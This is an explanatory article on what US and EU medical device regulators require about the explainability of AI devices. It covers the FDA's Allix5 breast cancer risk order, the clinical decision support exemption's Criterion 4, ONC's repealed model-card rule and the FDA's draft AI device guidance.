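# What medical device regulators actually require when they ask for explainability

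## How medical AI reaches the market and what regulators mean by explainability

In medical device regulation, explainability is the degree to which a person can understand how a device arrived at its output. It became more important with machine learning, in which software works out its own method from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These devices read X-rays, flag irregular heartbeats and estimate a patient's risk of disease, and often even their makers cannot explain in ordinary terms how a given image led to a given answer. Regulators have authorised them despite this, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over a thousand in the United States alone.

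### One opaque model, lawfully sold

On 30 May 2025 the FDA authorised Allix5, a program from the American company Clairity. It uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's chance, as a percentage, of being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. Clairity sells it as Clairity Breast. Patients of a Boston hospital can now request a score when they come for screening, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

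Allix5 is a deep learning model, a layered network of calculations whose numerical settings come from training on past mammograms. Constance Lehman, the radiologist who founded Clairity, said in *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, that the model can "detect changes in the breast tissue that the human eye can't see". If she is right, radiologists can't check a risk score by looking at the mammogram again.

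The FDA's (2025) authorisation order for Clairity set special controls, which are legally binding conditions on a type of device. Clairity had to prove that its model met preset accuracy targets on representative patients whose images had not been used in training, and give the FDA a technical description of the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs. The labelling, meaning the written information that comes with the device, must summarise the test results, break them down by subgroup and identify the patients for whom the device may not work. Once the product is on sale, Clairity must monitor it for changes in performance and tell users how it is currently performing. The order does not require a reason for any individual woman's score.

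Clairity tested its model on 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients at five sites, according to the FDA's decision summary, which is reproduced in *Allix5*, an entry in the consultancy Innolitics' device database. The main measure was the AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a woman who will get cancer above one who will not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.70, against a target of 0.64 based on the record of older risk calculators. The AUC fell to 0.66 when the analysis excluded women whose cancer was found by following up the same mammogram the model had assessed.

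The summary also reports the model's weaknesses. For the tenth of those remaining women with the highest scores, the predicted cancer rate was 8.65% and the observed rate was 5.73%, so the labelling advises caution with scores above 5%. Only 21 exams of women with breast implants preceded a cancer, which is too few to support any conclusion, and the labelling warns about this too. Clairity also failed to show that predicted and observed risk matched acceptably for Asian women, women under 50 or women 65 and over. The FDA noted that small samples, repeated testing or a real lack of effectiveness could each explain this, and authorised the device. A doctor who reads all of this learns when to distrust a score but not how the model produced it.

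### Intended use and the routes to market

US and EU law both treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The same image-sorting network can therefore be a medical device if one company sells it for diagnosis, but not if another sells it as a toy. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians. The exemption depends partly on whether the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice (Criterion 4).

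A device's intended use (in the EU, its intended purpose) is the maker's statement of what the device is for, who should use it and on whom. It determines what the maker has to prove. Clairity's statement covers women without known breast cancer and two-dimensional images from two models of mammography machine. Doctors are to consider the score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, and the device is not for detecting or diagnosing cancer. Clairity therefore had to show that the model predicts risk in a screening population, but not that it finds tumours, which would have required a different study.

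There are three main routes to the US market, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes them briefly:

- **510(k)**: the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. New clinical trials are usually unnecessary.
- **De Novo**: for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA creates a category for it and sets the special controls. Allix5 took this route.
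- **Premarket approval (PMA)**: for high-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence that this particular device is safe and effective, which often means trials.

A De Novo device can serve as the predicate for later 510(k) applications, as Pharmacy Times (2025) noted in its report on Clairity. The special controls in the De Novo order apply to every later device of the same type. If the FDA leaves a requirement out of them, later makers don't have to meet it as a special control. In November 2026, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for Mammo Risk, a product with the same purpose as Clairity's that predicts five-year breast cancer risk from 3D mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026).

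Most medical AI in the United States has reached the market through 510(k). In September 2026, Mesko counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, of which 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. The count reflects the FDA's 4 September update and decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported a separate analysis of the list to the end of 2025, in which 510(k) had the same share (1,376 of 1,430) and radiology accounted for about three quarters of the devices.

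The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public documents for AI terms. It warns that the list is not comprehensive and that the public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. Outsiders can learn from an order what the FDA made compulsory, but they cannot learn from a summary everything that a reviewer asked for and received.

The EU has no single agency that authorises devices. Its Medical Device Regulation sorts them by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or above. Makers of devices in these higher classes must have them assessed by a notified body, a private organisation designated by a member state. If the notified body is satisfied with the technical file and the maker's quality system, the maker may put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. *Transparency of AI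 in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* notes that the regulation also requires makers to give users the safety and quality information relevant to them. However, public evidence has been limited. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a survey of 100 CE-marked AI products in which only 36 had peer-reviewed performance data.

### The 2024 definitions

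In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The definitions in MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) are the nearest thing the three countries have to a common vocabulary:

- **Transparency** is the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to the people concerned. That information includes the intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.
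- **Logic** is information about how the device reached an output, or the basis for a decision.
- **Explainability** is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

The regulators treat logic and explainability as parts of transparency, so a maker can be largely transparent about a device that nobody can explain. They call it "valuable" to give users the logic of a model, but only "when this information is available and easily understood". The logic of a deep network like Clairity's will often be neither, so the principle, read literally, sets the lowest expectations for the makers of the most opaque models.

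*Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) traces the FDA's definition of transparency, including the words "when available", to a public workshop that the agency held in October 2021. It also lists what each group there wanted. Patients asked for details of the people in the training data and for notice when a device's performance changes. Clinicians asked for information on how devices perform in different populations, standard testing before authorisation and monitoring afterwards; some wanted to be able to trust a device without reviewing it in depth themselves. Industry asked for transparency that respects trade secrets. The list includes no request for the reasons behind a single output. This is weak evidence of what clinicians in general want, because the FDA ran the workshop and proposed the definition, but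 it fits the rules that followed.

Shawn Forrest, a biomedical engineer at the FDA, said at a conference in November 2023 that makers with an explainable algorithm should explain it so that users can second-guess the output. If the model is too complex to explain, he said, they should provide evidence, perhaps clinical evidence, to put it in context. He added that, for many such devices, users can do without knowing how the software works inside. *Providing context to AI/ML products may address explainability says FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2023) also reported that Hussein Ezzeldin, another FDA scientist on the panel, instead emphasized understanding why a product gave one output rather than others. These conference remarks were not binding, but Forrest's position is close to what the FDA did with Clairity eighteen months later.

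### What binds a maker and what does not

Only some official documents are legally binding, and much confusion about explainability comes from treating them all as rules. Statutes and regulations bind everyone they cover. A De Novo order with special controls is just as binding, but only on makers of that type of device. FDA guidance explains how the agency currently interprets the law and what it recommends, but a maker may meet the legal standard another way. Departing from guidance can still be slow and expensive because FDA reviewers use it to assess applications.

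Joint principles are weaker still. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's copy of the three regulators' 2024 text, describes them as "considerations" for good practice. A manufacturer does not break the law by ignoring them.

Trade writing often blurs this distinction. Ramnath and Narayanan, in *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*, describe transparency under an earlier set of joint principles, from 2021, as a requirement that is "not discretionary", and declare the era of black-box AI with good metrics over. That is hard to reconcile with the Clairity order. They are more plausible when they say that FDA reviewers increasingly write back to applicants to ask how a model derives its output and how it performs across patient groups. An applicant who wants clearance will answer whether or not a statute requires it to. But they illustrate this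 with a hypothetical case and don't say how many such letters the FDA has sent.

### Four questions under one word

Even within the FDA, explainability has more than one meaning. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, which is neither guidance nor enforceable, first defines it as a representation of the mechanisms by which an AI system operates. It then gives the main purpose of explainability as answering why a system made a particular decision. An engineer could satisfy one of these requests without the other. Ramnath and Narayanan use the word more broadly, to include the composition of the training data and accuracy by subgroup. Separating these requests makes it easier to see which of them the FDA made of Clairity.

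| Question | What an answer looks like | Did the 2025 order require it? |
|---|---|---|
| How was the model built? | The type of algorithm, the training data, and how the developers decided which past patients counted as having cancer | Yes, mostly in documents for the FDA |
| How well does it work? | An AUC of 0.70, with results by age, race and machine | Yes, in full for the FDA and in summary for users |
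| Why did it give this output? | The feature of this woman's mammogram that raised her score | No |
| How do its internals compute? | What the trained network's layers respond to and how they combine it | No, beyond the technical description |

A technical description seldom answers the last question, even if it appears to. It can give a network's number of layers, inputs and outputs without identifying what the network has learned to respond to.

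Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and ten of them are ill. With 90% sensitivity, it flags nine of the ten. With 90% specificity, it clears 891 of the 990 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 99, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Allix5 gives a percentage rather than a yes or no, so it has a sensitivity and specificity only once somebody chooses a cut-off. The researchers in the RSNA release, for example, classed women as high risk above 3%. The AUC sums up performance over all possible cut-offs.

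When makers of opaque models try to explain an output, they usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. The common example in radiology is a heat map that colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. The FDA glossary lists heat maps as one form of explanation, along with free text, similar cases from the data, and SHAP, a technique that assigns each input a share of the credit for the output. All of these are added to the model and can misdescribe it. Even when a heat map highlights the right patch of tissue, it may not show which feature of the patch mattered.

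An inherently interpretable model needs no such addition, because a person can follow the calculation itself. For example, a stroke risk score might give one point for high blood pressure, one for diabetes and two for being 75 or over, and a doctor can redo the sum on paper. The sum shows both why a patient scored four and how the model computes its output. Measuring how well the score predicts strokes still requires patient data, as it does for a deep network.

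A doctor can understand what an output means without knowing what caused it. According to the decision summary in Innolitics, an Allix5 score of 4% means that about four in a hundred women with similar mammogram features will have a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. The doctor can act on that score, for instance by comparing it with the threshold for extra screening, without knowing which features those were.

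People who act on numbers they cannot check risk automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A radiologist, for example, may pass over a faint shadow she would otherwise have noticed because the software marked nothing there. In the Clairity order, the FDA lists "overreliance on device output" among the risks to health. Its measures against that risk are labelling and a plan to monitor the device after sale, but not an explanation of the score.

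## The US test that turns on whether a clinician can review the basis

Under one part of US device law, how well a maker explains its software can decide whether the FDA regulates it at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. These include some clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. A maker whose product qualifies for this exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the device statute, doesn't need FDA authorisation and doesn't have the legal duties of a device seller.

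### Four criteria, all of them necessary

Software has to meet four criteria to qualify, and failing any one of them makes it a device. The statutory text appears, with the agency's reading of it, in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on the exemption. Put simply, the software must:

1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
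2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

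Criterion 3 covers only software for health professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers remains a device no matter how clearly the maker explains it. Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under device law, but only after giving notice, taking comments and finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

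### Images and signals stay regulated

Allix5, the breast cancer risk model from the previous section, fails Criterion 1 because it takes a mammogram as input. It would still be a device even if Clairity could explain every score perfectly. Simple software can fail for the same reason. The FDA's examples include programs that detect heart rate from an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace, which a nurse can do with a ruler.

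Most of the AI devices on the FDA's public list are for radiology, and the exemption offers their makers no reward for explaining anything.

Whether data count as medical information depends more on their form than on the medical question. A radiologist's written report counts, but the scan it describes does not. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA considers even five consecutive heartbeat intervals, copied into a patient's record from a portable monitor, to be a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally are not a pattern.

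A maker can therefore change whether the FDA regulates a product by changing the software's input. In one of the FDA's examples, a program takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program unless it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

### What the FDA recommends under Criterion 4

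The statute specifies very little of what a maker must disclose. It requires that the software be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The criterion does not mention algorithms, training data, validation studies or time pressure. These come from the guidance, which the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026 and which does not bind makers.

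The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four things:

- **Intended use.** The maker states the purpose of the product, which professionals should use it and on which patients.
- **Inputs.** The maker identifies the medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Method, data and validation.** In plain language, the maker summarises the general approach (an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning, for example). It describes the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they resemble her own patients. It also reports the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable.
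- **This patient.** The output gives relevant facts about the individual, and flags what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Makers may depart from the FDA's recommendations if a professional can still review the basis, because Congress wrote that requirement into law. But if a company ignores the recommendations and the FDA later decides that clinicians could not review the basis, the company has been selling an unauthorised device.

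The FDA's recommendations on the model's logic are fairly soft. The summary of the method "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon". The FDA says that a clear understanding of how the logic was applied to the patient will help the clinician, and gives the example of matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It wants adequate background information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the details that matter most for the decision first.

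### A kidney tool that passes and a mammography tool that fails

The guidance applies these recommendations to hypothetical products. One lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney failure, using the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the medical record. Another lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It meets Criterion 1 because it uses only her medical record and the findings in the radiologist's report, not the mammogram. Neither tool is for urgent decisions, and the FDA assumes their users have enough time and training.

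| | Kidney-failure treatment list | Mammography follow-up list |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the recommendations | Named practice guidelines | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites |
| Intended use, user and patients | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Inputs | Identified, with data quality requirements | Not adequately disclosed |
| Method, data and validation | A plain-language account, and guidelines that describe their supporting studies | Summary performance, but no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity |
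| This patient | How her details match the guideline's criteria, and whether any expected data are missing | Nothing on the key variables that influenced the recommendation |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

The FDA objects that a clinician cannot tell whether results from the mammography tool's 100,000 training cases would carry over to her own patients, so those cases do not help the tool pass the test. The FDA doesn't suggest that the tool is inaccurate.

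The objection about key variables is the closest the guidance comes to requiring a reason for an individual output. The 2025 order for Clairity contained no such requirement, so on this point the FDA expects more explanation from software it will never review than from a model it reviewed in detail.

The kidney and mammography tools differ in more than disclosure, since one follows published guidelines and the other uses a trained algorithm, so two other examples in the guidance make a cleaner comparison. Both tools rank FDA-authorised treatments by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool passes the test because it provides the full study reports and identifies those that most closely match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device even though its maker has disclosed the inputs. The FDA's reasoning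 does not consider which tool gives better advice.

It is less clear how a machine-learning model could pass. The FDA names AI techniques among the approaches a maker may summarise, so it has not ruled them out. But it works through only three examples of software that meets Criterion 4, and presents none of them as a trained model. One applies guidelines and another searches studies. The third suggests follow-up for lung patients based on their age and daily step count, and shows the clinician how each patient compares with similar people in the underlying database.

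### Why a sepsis alarm is always a device

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. Software that checks a patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device under the guidance, and better disclosure by the maker will not change that. The FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. An alarm also fails Criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output, while the criterion allows only support for the professional's own judgement.

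This limit comes from the FDA's interpretation of the statute, not its wording. The agency has never defined "time-critical", an omission that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) traces back to the guidance's 2022 version, so makers have to work from examples. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. It would not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements.

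Some cases are less clear. The FDA counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, though its example includes no alarm or deadline. A commentary in the National Law Review warned that the term could cover many health care settings, and that tools for those settings are still at higher risk of being classified as devices.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

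The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The most important change is to Criterion 3 and concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the criterion, because it does not give the professional a choice of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not plan to enforce the device rules against that product. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

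A maker that relies on enforcement discretion has weaker protection than one whose software meets all four criteria. Its product is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without action by Congress. Enforcement discretion also makes Criterion 4 matter to more companies, because a single-answer tool qualifies only if clinicians can review the basis for its answer.

The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, but Covington concluded that the overall approach to such software stayed the same. According to the National Law Review commentary, the January text still treated time-critical use as a failure of Criterion 3 in at least one place, apparently through an oversight. The FDA deleted such leftover references in the 29 January version, although several of the examples still cite "Criterion 3 or 4".

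Lawyers disagreed about how much the revision changes. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), it allows companies to sell more products without prior FDA review and is part of a wider move towards a hands-off approach. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental and points out that the statutory framework is the same. Both descriptions are fair, because the criteria haven't changed but the FDA has said it will tolerate a group of products that fail one of them.

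Developers had complained most about Criterion 4. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosures in the 2022 guidance as "virtually impossible to meet". Companies could not tell how to give clinicians enough information to check an output without revealing proprietary details. Covington also criticised the new version for not addressing AI, a strange omission given that many makers of AI tools will use the document to decide whether they need the FDA's permission.

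### What the exemption rewards

Oddly, the exemption lets makers of software that works from medical records avoid any FDA review of its accuracy by explaining it well. If they explain little, they have to submit to review, and reviewers then look mainly at accuracy, as they did with Allix5.

Suppose two companies develop rival tools that suggest follow-up based on a woman's written records. The first company discloses its inputs, its data and the variables behind each suggestion, and reports that the tool catches 70% of the women who need more tests. The second company's tool catches 90%, but the company will not disclose how. The first company can start selling without the FDA reviewing its study, while the second has to apply for authorisation and prove its figure. The FDA recommends that the first company describe its validation results to users, but the guidance sets no minimum score.

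Some lawyers see explanation as a way to keep software outside device regulation. The law firm Katten, writing in the National Law Review, told developers who want this to invest "above all" in labelling and interface transparency that support independent clinical judgement. The advice doesn't show how many companies have done so. Exempt software isn't on the FDA's list of authorised devices either, because it needs no application.

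The trade makes sense if the clinician can do the checking that the FDA gives up, as she probably can with the kidney tool. If the software recommends a treatment the patient doesn't qualify for, a doctor who looks at the guideline and the laboratory results will see the mistake. Low accuracy would matter less for this tool because she could catch each error.

The incentive doesn't affect software that analyses images or issues urgent alerts, because that software counts as a device in any case. A company that values its trade secrets may also prefer to go through review. The incentive can also push makers towards choices that have little to do with explanation, such as having software analyse the radiologist's report instead of the scan, or make predictions over a year instead of a day. Some of these choices lower the risk to patients, but others may only discard useful data.

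### Whether a label lets anyone check a complex model

The harder case is a trained model whose maker discloses everything the FDA recommends. Suppose the maker of the mammography tool fills all three gaps. A doctor can now read that the inputs are age, breast density, past biopsies and family history, and that the developers tested the model on patients from sites they had not used for training. The software also reports that density and family history counted most for her patient.

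With this information, the clinician may notice that the record has the family history wrong, or that the study included hardly any women like this patient. But she can't check the calculation. If the model gives density twice the weight it should, the screen will still list density and family history as the factors that counted most, and both facts about the patient will still be true. To find the error, she would need outcomes for many patients, which is the kind of evidence the FDA requires from device makers.

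The list of key variables may be wrong, because for a complex model it would often be a post-hoc explanation. The FDA asks for information about key variables but sets no standard for how faithfully that information must reflect the model.

Criterion 4 requires a company to intend its software to enable a review, but not to prove that clinicians carry one out or catch mistakes when they do. The FDA comes close to asking for such proof only when it says that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach meets the criterion. Disclosure under Criterion 4 therefore gives clinicians a real chance to spot bad inputs and unsuitable patients, but much less chance to spot a bad model.

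All of this assumes that the clinician reads the information. Another federal agency had already required similar information in health records and came to doubt that clinicians were looking at it.

### Source attributes in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare programmes. In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that added a disclosure requirement for predictive tools. The requirement covered technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That definition does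 not depend on whether the FDA considers the tool a device, so the rule also covered software that the Cures Act had exempted.

Developers could choose whether to include predictive tools in their certified software, but they had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each one they included. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and gives a deadline of 31 December 2024. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label, and others call it a model card.

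The source attributes overlap heavily with what the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, but they were compulsory for certified software. They set no standard of accuracy, and they described the tool as a whole without explaining why it flagged a particular patient. Mintz said the aim was to help users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. ONC was enthusiastic at first, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

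About a year after the deadline, ONC proposed dropping the requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, with one revision eliminating model cards. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) called the source attributes the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, and argued that the government was about to weaken oversight when it should be strengthening it.

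ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. ONC had scaled back much of its proposal and removed only 14 criteria, but it still repealed the model card requirements. Developers no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools under the certification rules, or keep either up to date (Pennic, 2026). The whole rule is estimated to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

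The repeal is final but does not take effect until 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule. Until then, the source attributes formally remain a condition of certification.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC justified the repeal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the compliance burden discouraged investment. If clinicians seldom look at compulsory disclosures on a screen, they may not look at voluntary ones in a product's labelling either. ONC was defending a repeal, and clinicians might pay more attention to facts about the patient than to a general card. Still, its observation weakens the assumption, relevant to the FDA's test, that a doctor who can review the basis will do so.

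Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted to keep the cards. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose software, govern its use and monitor its safety, rather than doctors on a shift. Those teams can compare a vendor's claims with a tool's results over hundreds of patients, which an individual doctor cannot do. The FDA guidance doesn't really provide for these teams, because Criterion 4 concerns what a professional can review when deciding about one patient.

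ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But Congress has excluded many of these tools from FDA regulation. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule now sets the only federal minimum standard for decision-support tools outside FDA review. That goes slightly too far, because a maker that stops disclosing its inputs, data and validation results could lose the exemption and be selling an unauthorised device. However, the FDA would first have to learn of the change, and exempt makers do not report to it. After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the purchase contract.

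## What the FDA asks makers of reviewed devices to disclose

If a product doesn't qualify for the exemption, its maker usually has to send the FDA an application before selling it. The FDA gets the whole application, the hospitals and clinicians who use the device get the labelling, and everyone else gets a public summary. Special controls make some of the information about the model in these documents compulsory. The FDA recommends including much more in a nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025.

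### What the special controls say about algorithms

The FDA publishes the special controls for a device type as a regulation, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has separate rules for several kinds of radiology software. One covers triage software, which checks scans for signs of an urgent problem and alerts a clinician to review those scans sooner. The maker must give the FDA a detailed description of the algorithms, including their inputs and outputs, "each major component or block", their effect on patient care and their limitations. It must also prove that the triage works, for instance by showing that clinicians review flagged scans sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each.

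Makers of triage software must state in the labelling which patients and users the device is for, which scanners it is compatible with and when it may fail. They must also summarise the test results, including those for subgroups, which gives hospitals the accuracy figures. The labelling does not have to describe the algorithm, so makers can explain how the software works to the FDA without telling hospitals.

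The rule for software that screens retinal images for disease is similar. According to the eCFR, the maker must document a "full characterization" of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms. The maker must also measure sensitivity and specificity for each condition the device reports, and how much the results vary with the user and the camera. The labelling must describe the device's outputs, summarise its performance and warn that it gives only a screening diagnosis. Unlike the radiology rules, this rule doesn't require results by patient subgroup.

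None of these rules requires a reason for an individual result, nor do the rules for software that detects or characterises suspected cancers and other findings on scans.

The triage rule also restricts what the software can show. It defines a triage device as one that does not mark or highlight a specific location in the original image. According to the FDA's product database, the device provides no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. A product that put a heat map over the scan would no longer fit this device type.

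The likely reason appears in FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that added the triage rule to the regulations. The FDA had created the device type in 2018 for ContaCT, a program made by Viz.ai. The order lists five risks, including the risk that doctors will use the alert to make a diagnosis, which is not its purpose. A highlighted patch of tissue could encourage this misuse. The FDA addresses all five risks with a combination of testing and labelling.

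Software that both detects and diagnoses is meant to show the radiologist where a suspected fracture or lesion is, and its maker must measure how accurate those locations are. The mark on the scan therefore has a known error rate, unlike most heat maps, but it doesn't explain why the software flagged that spot. The labelling for this type of software must also describe how to interpret the output, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an explanation.

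*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized*, an analysis of the FDA's list from 1995 to 2026, found that a large share of later clearances are based on a small number of De Novo classifications. The wording of those few rules therefore affects much of the market.

### The January 2025 draft

The special controls don't define how detailed a "detailed description" has to be. The FDA proposed an answer in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which its website still labelled a draft and "Not for implementation" in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the agency's lower-priority B-list. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved the guidance up to its top priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical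 robots next year*). The 12-month schedule is a goal rather than a deadline, and the text could still change.

Makers still have good reason to read the draft. The FDA (2025) based it partly on its experience reviewing AI devices, so it gives some idea of what reviewers already ask.

The FDA asks for a description of the model that would let "a competent AI practitioner" produce an equivalent one. This includes the architecture, input features, parameters, training method, any existing model the developers started from, and how they chose the cut-offs. The standard is demanding, but an engineer could use the description to build a network that behaves the same way and still not know why it flagged one patient and cleared another.

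The FDA asks for just as much detail about data. The maker should name the clinical sites, give the collection dates, and explain how experts established which patients had the disease and how often those experts disagreed. It should also explain how it kept the test data away from the developers. In general, the test data should come from different sites than the training data, and the draft guidance suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

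These details can reveal problems that are hard to find in the network's parameters. The FDA gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, in which a ruler lies next to the diseased skin. A model trained on them may learn to recognise rulers instead of the cancer. If the test photographs contain rulers too, it will still score well. A reviewer might suspect this error on learning that all the diseased cases came from one clinic.

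The draft also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. But a maker needs enough patients for a statistically sound result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it.

The table shows how the level of detail decreases from the application to the public summary. All the items are recommendations, but special controls make some of them compulsory for particular device types.

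| Information | Application, for the FDA | Labelling, for buyers and clinicians | Summary, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the maker built the model | Enough detail to produce an equivalent | High-level description | Class of model, such as a convolutional neural network |
| Inputs and outputs | Full description, with the screens users will see | Description, with what the output means | Included in the sample model card |
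| Training data | Named sites, dates, cleaning and expert labelling | Sources, sites, size and demographics | Size, source and demographics |
| Test results | Protocols, statistical plans and full results | Results overall and by subgroup | Overall and by subgroup in the FDA's sample |
| Known limits | Risk assessment, with measures to control each risk | All known limitations | Limitations of the model |
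| Reason for one output | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

The FDA counts administrators and others who decide whether to deploy a device among the device's users, so it intends the labelling for them as well as for clinicians. But labelling comes with the product, so a researcher who is not a customer may have only the summary.

### The FDA's own example of good disclosure

The draft ends with a sample public summary for a fictional product. The software reads ten seconds of a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) and looks for "Disease X", which the FDA defines as a heart wall at least 15 mm thick. The maker trained it on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks and tested it on data from 25,000 patients in five other health systems.

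The sample summary reports a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The FDA explains that if 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software will correctly flag 168 of them and wrongly flag 136 people without it. The summary also breaks down the results by race, age, hospital and ECG machine.

The FDA's draft guidance encourages device makers to provide model cards but doesn't require them or prescribe a format. It includes a completed example, with a warning that only 10% of participants were under 40, so performance in that group may be uncertain. The FDA made finalising the guidance a priority in the same month that ONC repealed its model card requirement for health records.

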